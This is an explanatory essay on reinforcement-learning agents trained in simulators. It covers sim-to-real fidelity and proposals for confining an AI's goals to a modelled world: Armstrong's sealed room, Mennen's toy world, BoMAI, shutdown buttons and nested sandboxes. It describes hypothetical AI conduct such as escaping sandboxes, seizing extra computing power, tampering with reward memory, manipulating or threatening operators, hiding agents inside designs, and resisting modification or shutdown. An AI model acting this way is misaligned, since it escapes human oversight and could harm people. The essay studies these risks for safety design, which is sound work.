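# Reinforcement-learning agents in simulated worlds, and how far the simulation can be trusted for safety

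## What a modelled world is, and the two ways trust in it can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, chooses an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that score well. It often needs millions of attempts, and the early ones go badly. Engineers training an agent to steer a robot therefore often let it practise in a simulator, a program that computes the result of each action, before transferring what it has learned to real equipment. Other agents never control equipment. They use a model of a patient, a machine or a branch of mathematics to search for a plan, and people decide what to do with that plan.

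In all these cases the agent works in a modelled world, which is a description in code or rules of what can happen and what the agent can do about it. Trust in a modelled world can fail in two ways, either because the agent affects things outside the model or because the model is wrong about what it represents. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

### An arm that pulls tissue aside

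In keyhole surgery, somebody has to lift fat and connective tissue out of the way before the surgeon can reach a target such as a tumour on the kidney underneath. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, built a very simple simulation of this job. At each step the agent receives the gripper's state (open or closed), the positions of its tip and the current target, and the distance between them. It can then move the tip half a millimetre forward or backward along each axis, or hold still. The reward rises as the tip nears its target. It lies between −1 and −0.5 at each step before the gripper takes hold, and between −0.5 and 0 afterwards. Touching an organ or leaving a marked-off workspace subtracts a further 1.

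These pieces make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a task: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the arm got there. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. Today that rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers.

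What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counted less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ sets how fast the weights on later rewards shrink. Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues trained a tissue-pulling agent with γ = 0.995 (*Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation*, 2024; experiments from 2022). A reward 200 steps ahead then counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead, where their episodes end, for less than 1%. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), here 200, which is called the effective horizon and is roughly how many steps ahead count.

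Pore and colleagues observe that agents trained with harm as a penalty in the reward maximise long-run reward and do not avoid the rare, very bad step. Under their reward values, a shortcut that brushes an organ for one step but saves three steps of approach would increase the total reward. The contact carries a penalty of 1, while the three extra steps would have reduced the reward by at least 1.5.

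A designer who wants to forbid that trade can take harm out of the reward and limit it separately. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) sets this out as a constrained MDP, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost stays within a limit. That limit has to be on the same scale as the discounted sum. With γ = 0.995, a contact at step 500 adds only about 0.08 to the sum, so a designer who means "at most five contacts per operation" and enters the number 5 would allow some sixty contacts around that step. The limit also applies to an average over operations, which can hide a severe failure. A policy that touches nothing in 99 operations and leans on an organ for a hundred steps in the next has the same undiscounted average as one that makes a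 single one-step contact every time. Pore and colleagues knew of cost limits but kept the penalty, because in the work they reviewed the limits hampered exploration and made agents worse at the task.

The agent in this example receives exact positions. An agent that works from a camera has only evidence of the true state, so its task is a partially observable MDP. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions. Scheikl and colleagues used only the four most recent camera images.

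### Worlds made from physics, from data and from axioms

In some simulators, people write equations for how instruments, tissue and fluids move, and the computer solves them step by step. Scheikl and colleagues used the finite element method, which divides the tissue into small tetrahedra and computes how they deform. Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026) consider that method often too computationally demanding for robot learning. Their surgical simulator, *CRESSim-Neo*, represents tissue as particles under distance and volume constraints, which a graphics card can enforce in many scenes at once. On the toy problem of balancing a pole on a cart, it computes up to 2.03 million steps a second across 8,192 parallel copies. Both simulators simplify grasping by attaching the tissue to the tool, so the agent cannot learn about grasps that slip. Scheikl and colleagues' program does this once the gripper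 is below the surface and within 3 mm of the right spot, and *CRESSim-Neo* does it in its retraction task.

A world model is a neural network trained on recorded observations and actions to predict the next state and the reward. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the current work to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who showed in 2018 that an agent could train entirely on such a network's output. The Dreamer agents later learned complex behaviour solely from sequences generated by their world models. DeepMind's MuZero predicts only the quantities needed for planning, yet reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to their rules.

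A world model learns its physics from data, so nobody can find its mistakes by reading through written rules. The data do give some indication of where the model can be trusted. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a bound on the error in evaluating a policy. The bound combines the model's own error with the distance between that policy and the policy that collected the data. By that measure, an agent that discovers a new way of acting is moving away from the region where its world model is dependable.

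Formal systems have exact rules. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind agent that works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The state is the list of what holds so far and what remains to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that transforms this list, and Lean alone determines the outcome. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so short proofs score best. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives γ = 1 as the typical choice here. With this value, every step counts equally and the formula for the effective horizon no longer applies. The sum of rewards stays finite only because each attempt ends.

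Such an agent is trained and used in the same program, so a tactic that works in training also works in use. But the statement it is given to prove may not match the original problem. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, and trained AlphaProof on these whether or not the translations were faithful. Mistranslations do no harm in training, because AlphaProof can prove or disprove a mistranslated problem as well as any other. If a mathematician's question is mistranslated, though, AlphaProof may give a valid proof that answers a different question.

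A model is self-consistent when it contains no contradictions, but many self-consistent models are false. For example, a simulator in which fat never tears, however hard the arm pulls, can be entirely self-consistent. Checking the simulator only against itself won't reveal the error, because finding it requires knowing how real fat behaves. Still, it would be unreasonable to require a model to be true in every respect. According to Zhu, a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. We therefore have to specify a simulator's purpose before we can judge whether it is good enough.

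### Scope and fidelity

Scope is the part of the world that the agent is meant to affect and take into account. A scope failure occurs when an agent acts outside the modelled world, for instance by interfering with the computer that runs the simulation. This is of little concern for Scheikl and colleagues' policy, because the network outputs only three velocities and nothing in its training refers to the machine it runs on. It is a real concern for a capable planner that knows about the machine and its operators. In his 2015 proposal *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!*, Stuart Armstrong has a powerful AI treat a simulated patient, and tries to define a goal for which nothing outside the model counts.

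Fidelity is whether what works in the model also works in reality. A policy whose scope is limited to its simulated patient can still injure a real one once someone connects it to a robotic arm. Improving the simulator does not settle whether a policy's scope is limited in this way. Armstrong warned that the closer the virtual world is to the real one, the more likely it is that something dangerous devised inside it would also be dangerous outside.

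*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the differences between a simulator and reality from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a given policy's expected return in the simulator and in reality. The performance gap is one way to measure the sim-to-real gap. A simulator can be wrong in many ways that don't affect how a robust policy performs.

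Scheikl and colleagues trained agents to a 100% success rate in simulation, then ran the real arm on a silicone sheet from 32 starting positions. In one condition, the simulator mirrored the real gripper's position and supplied the images, so the mechanics were real but the pictures were simulated. One agent succeeded in all 32 trials in this condition, even though the simulator left out the behaviour of the arm's cables. A second agent, trained on images that a neural network had repainted to resemble camera pictures, succeeded in 25 trials in the same condition and 16 with the real camera. The unmodelled mechanics did not harm the first agent's performance but apparently harmed the second's, so it makes little sense to quote a single sim-to-real gap for a simulator.

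Theory does supply a ceiling. Scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R and its next-state probabilities by at most ε_T in total. The simulation lemma, as *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) states it, then limits the difference between a policy's value in the model and in reality to

ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

The effect of reward errors on the predicted return grows with the effective horizon, and the effect of errors about what happens next grows with its square. With ε_T = 0.01 and perfect rewards, the ceiling on the error in the return is 0.45 at a horizon of 10 steps, where the highest possible return is 10. At the tissue-pulling horizon of 200 steps, the ceiling is 199 out of 200, which guarantees almost nothing. Once ε_T exceeds 1−γ, as it does here, the formula vastly overestimates the error because the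 probability errors it adds up soon total more than 1. Errors still compound enough that some researchers let an agent run for fewer than ten steps at a time inside a learned model.

### Where the errors come from

NVIDIA's guide *What Is the Reality Gap?* attributes errors in robot simulators to approximation, wrong values and missing dynamics. Limited observation is another source of error.

- Numerical approximation. A simulator advances in discrete time steps, and between steps one object can sink into another or momentum can vanish. Smaller steps help and cost computing time. Over a long task the small errors accumulate.
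- Wrong parameters. Masses, lengths and friction are never exactly right, and they drift as parts wear. A policy tuned to the wrong friction or mass may overshoot or stop short.
- Effects left out. Motors lag behind their commands, batteries sag under load, networks delay messages. Scheikl and colleagues also found their simplified collision model somewhat more permissive than reality, and blamed it for the collisions on long paths.
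- States the agent cannot tell apart. In *Sim-to-Real Surgical Robot Learning and Autonomous Planning for Internal Tissue Points Manipulation* (2023) the true state is the position of every node in a piece of tissue, but the agent receives only how far two chosen points are from where they should be. Two sheets under quite different tension can give the same reading and respond differently to the same pull. Treating that reading as the full state did not give good results.

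Better measurement can shrink some of these. It helps less with turbulence and other chaotic processes, where a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one even if the model is perfect.

### Plans, policies and test results

How much an error matters depends on what people take from the model. Sometimes they take a plan, as in Armstrong's idea that people would study how the AI cured the simulated patient and adapt the method. Before anyone uses the plan, a reader then has time to notice that a step relies on something the model got wrong. This protection depends on how well the reader understands the plan, and people may approve one on trust if it is too long or too strange to follow. Scope also matters a great deal here, because an agent with aims outside the model could most obviously pursue them through the plan.

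When a policy controls a machine directly, each output becomes a movement before anyone can review it, so errors in the model become errors in movement. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may owe its high score to the simulator's inaccuracies, a problem known as model exploitation, and that transferring it to a real robot can endanger the robot and anyone nearby. Policies that control machines are mostly narrow, so the danger comes almost entirely from the simulation's lack of fidelity.

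People can also use the simulator to test an agent and judge it by the results. Ou and colleagues want surgical simulators to serve as both training grounds and testbeds, but an effect missing from the simulator will then be missing from both the training and the test. Armstrong thought it unsafe to check that an AI behaves well in a virtual world and then let it act in the real one, because the two differ too much to reason from one to the other. Simulated results can mislead badly even for a narrow skill. *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants of a policy for taking over a surgical retractor. The variant that ranked third in simulation, with 88% of grasps successful, came last on the real arm, with 22%.

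## Defining the agent's goal inside the model

An agent told to cure a patient has reason to consider everything that affects the patient, including the hospital's budget and the people who could switch the agent off. Armstrong chose a simulated patient to remove that reason.

### The sealed room

*AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* starts from an extremely detailed model of a sealed room. The room holds a person, a month's supply of food, drink and air, and medical equipment, including programmable surgical tools, apparatus for mixing chemicals and a loudspeaker. The model also specifies the channels through which commands enter the room and results leave it. The designers give the person an advanced cancer and define, as well as they can, what counts as being alive and free of it. The AI must find a series of commands after which the modelled person meets that definition, and then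 report what it did.

Armstrong expects the early attempts to go wrong. Most likely the AI will kill the patient, because the definition has a loophole nobody noticed. The designers then tighten the definition, perhaps add equipment, reset the room and run the AI again. After a few rounds the AI should produce something that people would accept as a cure, and the designers can study how it works and adapt it. They can also vary the cancer between runs and require one method that works on every version.

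Designers can fix a mistake in this loop by rerunning the simulation, whereas they might get only one try at wording a goal in the real world. But Armstrong warns that designers who keep changing the room until they like the result are selecting for their own approval, and they may approve a treatment that isn't safe. When he reworked the proposal in 2016, he gave the example of an AI that is asked to cure the flu and designs a virus that makes people almost immune to flu but kills them a few years later. Testers who checked only for immunity would release the virus.

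The AI might also build a second general intelligence inside the room to do the work. To prevent this, Armstrong would ask the AI whether the room's history contains a second intelligence, and change the room until the answer is no. He would not write a ban into the goal, because the AI would look for ways around an imperfect one. The AI has no reason to answer falsely as long as its answer cannot affect its score, which depends on resetting the AI between runs. If its score carried over, an honest answer that lost it a useful helper would also lower its reward.

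As a further precaution, the powerful AI would write a smaller program, a subagent with strict limits on memory and speed, to operate the room instead of doing so itself. A program on a physical computer might find spare capacity elsewhere, so Armstrong would run the subagent in an extension of the model, where the limits are exact. He would also make the patient obedient and not very bright, so that the AI has no need to manipulate him and can't use him for complicated tasks.

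All of this assumes a nearly perfect model. Armstrong thought modelling the patient would take at least a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a person's brain in software. For poorer models, he tentatively suggested running the limited subagent in a real room that roughly matches the modelled one and stopping if anything looked dangerous. Another tentative idea was to have the AI return a broad class of strategies instead of its single best one. He called the general problem unsolved. It largely disappears for abstract mathematics, where people can already write down the whole world, as they do for AlphaProof in Lean.

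### Two descriptions of one program

The modelled room is also a pattern of charges in a real computer's memory, so it is unclear what a goal "about the room" refers to. Alex Mennen, a writer on AI alignment, described two ways to view an AI that works on such a toy world.

An AI acting in a simulated world can be described in two ways. In the first, it is a physical program trying to bring a physical computer into a certain state. A clever program of this kind might break into other machines for more processing power. In the second, it is an abstract computation trying to achieve a result in another abstract computation. Nothing that happens to a physical computer changes an abstract computation, just as smashing a calculator doesn't change the sum of 7 and 5. If this second AI tricked its operators into giving it more hardware, it would alter only their copy of the calculation, which wouldn't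 help it achieve its goal.

Mennen thought an AI was safer the more closely the abstract description matched it. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour until the program finds a way to affect the world outside the simulation. A good record inside the simulation therefore can't show which description applies, and the designer needs an argument based on how the agent works.

Mennen intended the toy world for engineering. People would give it physics and materials like ours and build what the AI designed. When a design failed, they would find the discrepancy, correct the model and try again. The worst outcome Mennen foresaw was a design that itself contains an agent, one built to work out what sort of world it is in. Such an agent would do something sensible in the toy world but, once people built it, would find humans to manipulate and computers to hack. Mennen suggested rejecting designs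 that contain agents, or allowing only agents that confine their efforts to the toy world and build only agents with the same restriction. A critic objected that the suggestion would be much more useful with a method for carrying it out, or at least a proof that one exists, and Mennen agreed.

### Ways to make the outside irrelevant

The most direct method is a fixed-model planner, which receives its model from the designers and never revises it. One commenter on *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* compared the simulated room to a very large formal problem, like finding the shortest path through a maze. The maze contains no computer and no operator, so no plan for solving it can involve them. This works only if the agent considers a single world. If it weighs many candidate worlds by their simplicity, some may contain the machine it runs on, and critics doubt that a powerful planner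 can work without searching over many worlds in this way.

Resets and short episodes limit what an agent can gain by acting outside the simulation. Another commenter imagined an AI concluding that the only true cure was to stop the people who kept giving its patients cancer. Armstrong replied that the designers should define the goal over the model alone and reset the AI after each episode, so that future patients don't matter to it. A steep discount has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of an immediate one, but the agent would also neglect any treatment that takes 100 steps to work.

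The commenter wasn't satisfied, and gave the example of an AI that plays a shooting game against people. Its goal is entirely inside the game, but it could look up an opponent's identity and use the chat channel to unsettle them, because the game takes input from the real world during play. Resetting the AI between games would not prevent this. Armstrong's room has an advantage here if it takes no real-world input during a run, so designers need both to block that input and to reset the AI between runs.

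*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines the two in a physical room. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), learns its model from experience. A human operator sits in the room with the computer, reads BoMAI's text on a screen, types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. No information leaves while the door is shut. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and BoMAI gets 0 for each remaining step. Since BoMAI chooses its actions only for the current episode's reward, anything it could cause outside the room would happen too late to increase that reward.

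BoMAI has to learn that fact about the room. Cohen and colleagues describe a rival belief that fits the same experience: the reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, not what the operator enters. An agent with this belief might trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that tampers with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with it, the two beliefs have made identical predictions, so the data can't distinguish them.

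BoMAI's designers set its prior, the weight each candidate model has before any evidence, to favor models that use less memory during an episode. A candidate can use only ℓ cells of memory to compute events during an episode, but has unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1, so each extra cell lowers the weight. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode needs more cells than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens, so it gets a lower prior weight.

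Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. In a harmless model, an episode's rewards do not depend on what its actions cause outside. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't harmless needs more memory than the true model.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten standard test tasks for reinforcement learning. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median and used the width of its widest layer as a stand-in for memory. Tasks with two to four state variables needed 8 to 24 units, and the two with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. The two 24-variable tasks are an ordinary and a harder version of the same walking task, so the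 number of variables can't explain the fourfold difference between them. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say a better test would compare one world with a larger world that contains it.

BoMAI is also far from practical. Its algorithm would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, and the safety result doesn't guarantee anything about its early behaviour. The authors expect it to learn that an open door ends the rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to plan there, but they offer this as intuition.

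The seal also doesn't make BoMAI's answers correct, since a convincing wrong cure gets as much reward as a right one. The 2021 version proposes putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early. Another variant scores the agent by how well its text helps the operator predict events. BoMAI could also threaten the operator with harm in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would lack force, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing there.

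*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) includes "STEM AI", a design that restricts what the agent learns about. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it considers nothing beyond those problems. An AI with no detailed model of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

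Hubinger does not think the restriction is enough by itself, because a system that considers only its own problems could still create other systems that consider more. He thinks developers could prevent this by either stopping any goal-directed search from arising inside the trained network or making sure that all such search is short-sighted. The restriction also makes a system less useful. Such a system could bring large benefits in areas such as protein folding, but it can't help align other AI systems, because that task involves thinking about humans. The approach might also make dangerous AI easier to build without making it safer.

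STEM AI also conflicts with the cancer room. Armstrong's patient is a model of a human, and the more faithful the model is, the more the AI can learn from it about manipulating people. In 2016 Armstrong advised keeping human-like minds out of the virtual world. A designer who follows that advice can still model cells or proteins, and could ask for drugs that bind to a given site, but can't test them on a model of a whole person.

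### A rule for stopping

The 2016 version also gives the agent a reason to shut down if the real world interferes with the virtual one. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and has a complete model of that machine, including the agent itself. It considers hypothesis H1, that the model is exactly right, and hypothesis H2, that random bits in the virtual world sometimes flip. A program that runs correctly never produces such a flip, so a flip is a sign that something outside is interfering. The agent should also become more suspicious if it finds that it has abilities the model can't explain.

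Pressing a button stops the virtual world, with the agent in it, and signals the operators. The agent maximises

u* = r^T((u|H1) + (2|H2)).

Here u is the task score, between 0 and 1, T is the time step at which the agent presses the button, and r is a discount factor slightly below 1. The task score counts only if H1 is true. If H2 is true, the agent gets 2 for pressing the button, which is more than the highest possible task score. The sooner it presses, the less discounting reduces this reward.

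The formula leaves some details open, but one reading is easy to work through. Suppose the task takes n steps, yields u = 1 on completion and nothing before, and the agent's suspicion p (the probability it gives to H2) stays constant. Pressing at once is worth 2p. Finishing first and then pressing is worth r^n((1−p) + 2p), or r^n(1+p). The agent therefore stops at once when

p > r^n/(2 − r^n).

For a task of 100 steps, this threshold is 0.22 at r = 0.99 and 0.83 at r = 0.999. The more patient agent would keep working even if it were 80% sure that something was interfering with its world. A lower r makes the agent more cautious, but can make it useless for long tasks. At r = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 1 in 46,000, so almost any suspicion of interference would end the run.

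A designer could instead raise the bonus for stopping. Raising it from 2 to 100 lowers the threshold for 100 steps at r = 0.999 from 0.83 to about 0.09. But if the agent can cause interference itself, a bigger bonus gives it more reason to do so. Armstrong thought the definition could probably be improved and might involve unfortunate trade-offs.

Those trade-offs may be hard to avoid. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do it, and that more patient agents will give up more.

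Armstrong had earlier hoped for an agent that knows about outside influence but ignores it. The agent would look for the best action that its own machine could compute without being modified, so it would avoid modifying itself. He dropped the idea because an agent committed to staying unmodified also has reason to stop other people from modifying it, which is a goal in the real world.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, make shutdown the AI's only final goal, partly so that shutdown can act as a trip wire for dangerous capabilities. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts down instead of working.

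*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes getting work out of such an agent by putting the shutdown button out of easy reach. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI out. For instance, visiting a certain public website could open the inner sandbox, so an AI that gained free access to the web would use that access to reach the button and shut down. A weaker AI can't reach the button, so it settles for its second-best option, which is to be helpful.

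Conitzer's button responds to the AI's abilities and Armstrong's responds to interference, so a designer could want both. The sandboxes could fail if the AI gains power in order to reach the button, or if the operators strengthen the inner sandbox after each escape until the button no longer protects anyone. If the AI stayed in for years, people might also come to depend on it before it escaped. Armstrong's agent does a separate task in each run, so stopping it early should lose little more than that run.

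### Whether a fixed-model agent can invent anything

Some readers of *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* doubted that an agent with a fixed model would be worth having. One imagined writing code for blood flow, a tumour and a scalpel, and giving it to a planner. The result would be an amazingly good surgical machine that might even find a surprising way to cut off a tumour's blood supply, but it could never invent a new tool, because its model would have no way to represent one. An agent that could add new tools to its model might also discover that it can use psychological manipulation of the experimenters as a tool.

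Others answered that a well-defined world can still hold things nobody has thought of. Humans invent tools all the time from a fixed stock of elementary particles. If the model includes the laws of physics, the AI can combine atoms into a new drug, or use the instruments in the room to build others. On this view, a new tool is a new arrangement of things already in the model, so the agent can use it without revising anything.

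Each side seems right about the model it has in mind. If the model's basic items are "scalpel" and "tissue", the agent can find new operations but no new drugs. If they are atoms, it can find new drugs, but people have to get the chemistry right and the computer has far more to search through. Fixed rules don't prevent novelty, since AlphaProof finds proofs that nobody gave it while Lean's rules stay the same, but an agent with a fixed model can't discover that its rules are wrong.

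One commenter suggested pausing the simulation whenever it gets too far into areas where the model is uncertain, running a real experiment, and feeding the result back in. Only people would revise the model, never the agent. The drawback is that information from the real world would regularly enter the model, and an agent that remembered earlier runs might learn to influence that information.

### The simulated patient's welfare

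A commenter objected on ethical grounds that if the simulation of a person with cancer is good enough to be conscious, the designers have built a torture chamber. Armstrong admitted that he hadn't considered this, but replied that the patient was only the first example to occur to him and that death, perhaps a painful one, was more likely than deliberate torture. He added that he knew people who might volunteer if it would cure cancer worldwide. The commenter answered that the patient could still face long periods of intense pain unless somebody tells the AI to use anaesthesia.

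The proposal's design strengthens the objection. Armstrong expects the first runs to kill the patient, and each repair starts another run with a new patient or the same one restored. A volunteer might consent to being copied, but that consent may not cover every copy. Whole-brain emulation would make a cure trustworthy, but it is also the feature most likely to make the patient conscious.

The commenter mentioned making the patient brain-dead. That would remove most of the worry and still let people study the tumour and the other organs. But people would learn little from it about how a treatment affects a working brain, so they would have to learn about confusion, pain or memory loss from real patients.

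## Judging whether the agent will stay within the model

Armstrong's and Mennen's proposals both rely on an agent that gains nothing by acting outside its model. Whether a particular agent is like that depends on what it knows, what it can do and how it chooses between plans. Critics have suggested several ways an agent with a goal inside the model could still come to act on the real world.

### Outside influence and computing power

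One commenter on *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* argued that the real world matters to the AI's goal as long as it can affect the model. But a planner with a fixed model still has no reason to act on the real world, just as a navigation program that measures distances on a stored map has no reason to move road signs.

If an agent learns from the rewards a physical machine delivers, anything that changes the machine's output could reinforce a habit, whatever the designers meant the reward to represent. Engineers can stop the learning before they deploy the agent, but the policy keeps the habits it already has.

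Computing power raises a harder problem, because it would help with almost any goal, even one about an abstract calculation. A commenter on Mennen's proposal pointed out that an AI could use extra machines to think, leave the toy world unchanged, and probably find a better answer. To prevent this, the designers would need an AI that wants to know what it would do in the toy world without modification or extra computing power. The commenter thought such an AI would be very hard to build.

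Mennen answered by putting the AI inside the toy world as well. In this version, a small world with physics like ours and an idealised computer exists among all possible mathematical structures, and the AI runs on that computer. People on Earth only calculate what happens there. The small world contains no Earth to take power from, so the AI would reject any attempt to do so as a waste of effort. The commenter had called the picture fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. They found this version clearer but weren't sure it had changed any of their beliefs.

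Mennen's answer works when the model includes the agent's own computer, with a fixed speed and memory. More often, the agent is a program that runs outside the toy world, plans moves inside it, and would plan better with more time. Such a program may be harmless only because it has no way to get more time. AlphaProof, for example, would probably find more proofs with a longer search, but none of its tactics can get it more computing power.

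### Leaks, and a circuit that became a radio

The computer may fail to keep the toy world separate from the real one. One commenter compared the toy world to quantum cryptography, which is perfectly secure in theory, but early devices sent several particles where the theory called for one, so an eavesdropper could intercept some of them. Ordinary memory chips have a similar weakness, since a program that reads some rows of memory very quickly can flip bits in neighbouring rows.

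Mennen was not worried about information leaking out of the toy world. People let some out whenever they look at a result, and extra leaks do no harm if the agent has no reason to use them. Leaks into the toy world seemed more serious. Mennen thought engineers could make hardware as reliable as they liked with enough error correction, but added that an expert might disagree.

An experiment described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) partly inspired Mennen's proposal. Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. He connected ten transistors to a grid of electronic switches that a computer could set in any pattern. An evolutionary algorithm tried different wirings, measured each circuit's output and bred new wirings from the ones that scored best. Networks of transistors almost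 never oscillate by chance, so Layzell also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits didn't oscillate stably but had become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond measuring period for the circuits to get a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, although they weren't put there for that purpose.

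Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their wiring, and failed without it.

The evolutionary algorithm had no information about radio and selected circuits only by their score. It found the receivers because it tested real circuits in a real room, where any signal could affect the measurement. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced them. The designers of a simulation have to specify in advance how each signal affects each component, and they leave out whatever they consider irrelevant. The oscillators that worked in hardware did not oscillate in simulation, even with all the expected stray capacitance included.

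Mennen concluded that a search confined to a computer model would not have found the receiver, because the model would not have contained the radio signals. This advantage of searching in a model doesn't depend on the agent's motives. Engineers may want to finish the training on real equipment to correct for the simulator's errors, but they then lose the advantage, because the search can use anything in the room.

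### When the outside world is the simpler explanation

Another objection to Mennen's proposal is that the agent might start planning with a model that includes our universe. Finding the best plan in a detailed world usually takes too much computation, so a capable agent would look for simpler models of that world to plan with. One critic pointed out that it might come across a model of our whole universe, in which the toy world runs on a computer. This model is false as an account of an abstract toy world. But if the agent tests it by trying to exploit a leak, the test may succeed, because the toy world really is running on a computer in our universe.

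How seriously the agent takes such a model depends on how many bits it takes to write down. A standard rule gives a description of b bits a prior weight of 2^−b, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose a direct description of the toy world takes D bits. The rival description needs P bits for the laws of our physics, plus L bits to say where the computer is and how to read the toy world from its memory. As long as nothing leaks, both descriptions predict the same observations, and the odds in favour of the direct one are

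2^(P+L−D) to 1.

Nobody knows the true figures, but invented ones show how the comparison works. Suppose P + L is 100,000 bits. If a board game takes 2,000 bits to describe, the direct description is ahead by a factor of 2^98,000. A sealed room with a patient might take a billion bits, mostly for the details of the patient's brain and body. If the designers copied the patient from a real person, the rival description could get those details from physics and an address, which would put it ahead by a factor of 2^999,900,000.

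The second result depends heavily on L. Fewer than a thousand bits can specify any place and moment in the observable universe, but quantum physics makes many events random. The rival description would also have to specify enough of those events to produce this particular computer and patient, which could use up much of the saving.

The critic concluded that a toy world is safe if and only if its description is shorter than that of the physical world and the toy world together, but a short description may not be enough. The board game's lead of 98,000 bits is only about 12 kilobytes. If a leak let the agent read that much outside data, and the rival description predicted the data while the direct one treated it as random noise, the lead would disappear. A long description isn't always dangerous either, because an agent can believe in the outside world and still have no reason to act there,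 as BoMAI's designers intended.

The argument doesn't apply to a fixed-model planner, which gives the toy world a weight of 1 and every rival a weight of 0, because no evidence can raise a weight of 0. The critic replied that such a planner would be too weak. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 plans, far too many to check one by one. A strong planner needs shortcuts, and the critic thought that looking for them was the same search through hypotheses that the designers had meant to rule out. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal similarly demanded a proof that no model the AI could form contains more than the sealed room. Without that proof, the designers could safely run a solver over the possible plans, but not an AI that improves itself.

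AlphaProof is some evidence that this dilemma is less strict than it sounds. Its neural network learns which tactics look promising, while Lean's rules stay fixed. So an agent can learn shortcuts without changing the rules of its world, at least where people can specify that world completely. Nobody has proved that the network contains only mathematics, but training rewards it only for finishing proofs.

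### Designs that contain agents

An agent that never leaves its model can still produce a design that causes harm outside it, such as a design containing a hidden agent. Mennen conceded that finding a way to allow only agents that stay within the toy world might be about as hard as making a general-purpose AI safe, though this seemed intuitively unlikely.

Testing a design in the toy world might not expose an agent hidden in it, because the agent could wait to cause trouble until people built the design. Limiting the design's size might help. A typical drug molecule takes a few hundred bits to describe, which is too few for a program that could recognise its surroundings, but a factory's control software is large enough to contain one. The limit would not prevent designs that are dangerous without being agents, such as Armstrong's delayed-action virus.

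The designers also can't ban agents if they want the AI to design better AI, which was one of the uses Mennen had in mind. Mennen hoped for a formal definition of "acts only on the toy world" that could serve as a requirement for every new design. The plan depends on having this definition. With it, an AI could design a more capable successor because people had given it that task, and people could inspect the successor before deciding whether to run it.

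### Which agents fit the assumption

Agents that play board games or prove theorems come closest to what Armstrong and Mennen had in mind. People can specify these agents' worlds exactly and in few bits, the agents can only make legal moves, and every attempt ends. But the task alone doesn't show whether an agent will stay within the model, because general-purpose language models also play chess and write Lean proofs, and they contain a great deal of other knowledge.

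Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which describes computers, laboratories, companies and AI itself. The model's hypotheses therefore already include the outside world, and a short description of the toy world can't remove it. Anyone judging an agent built on such a model has to rely on the agent's goals and on what its actions can affect.

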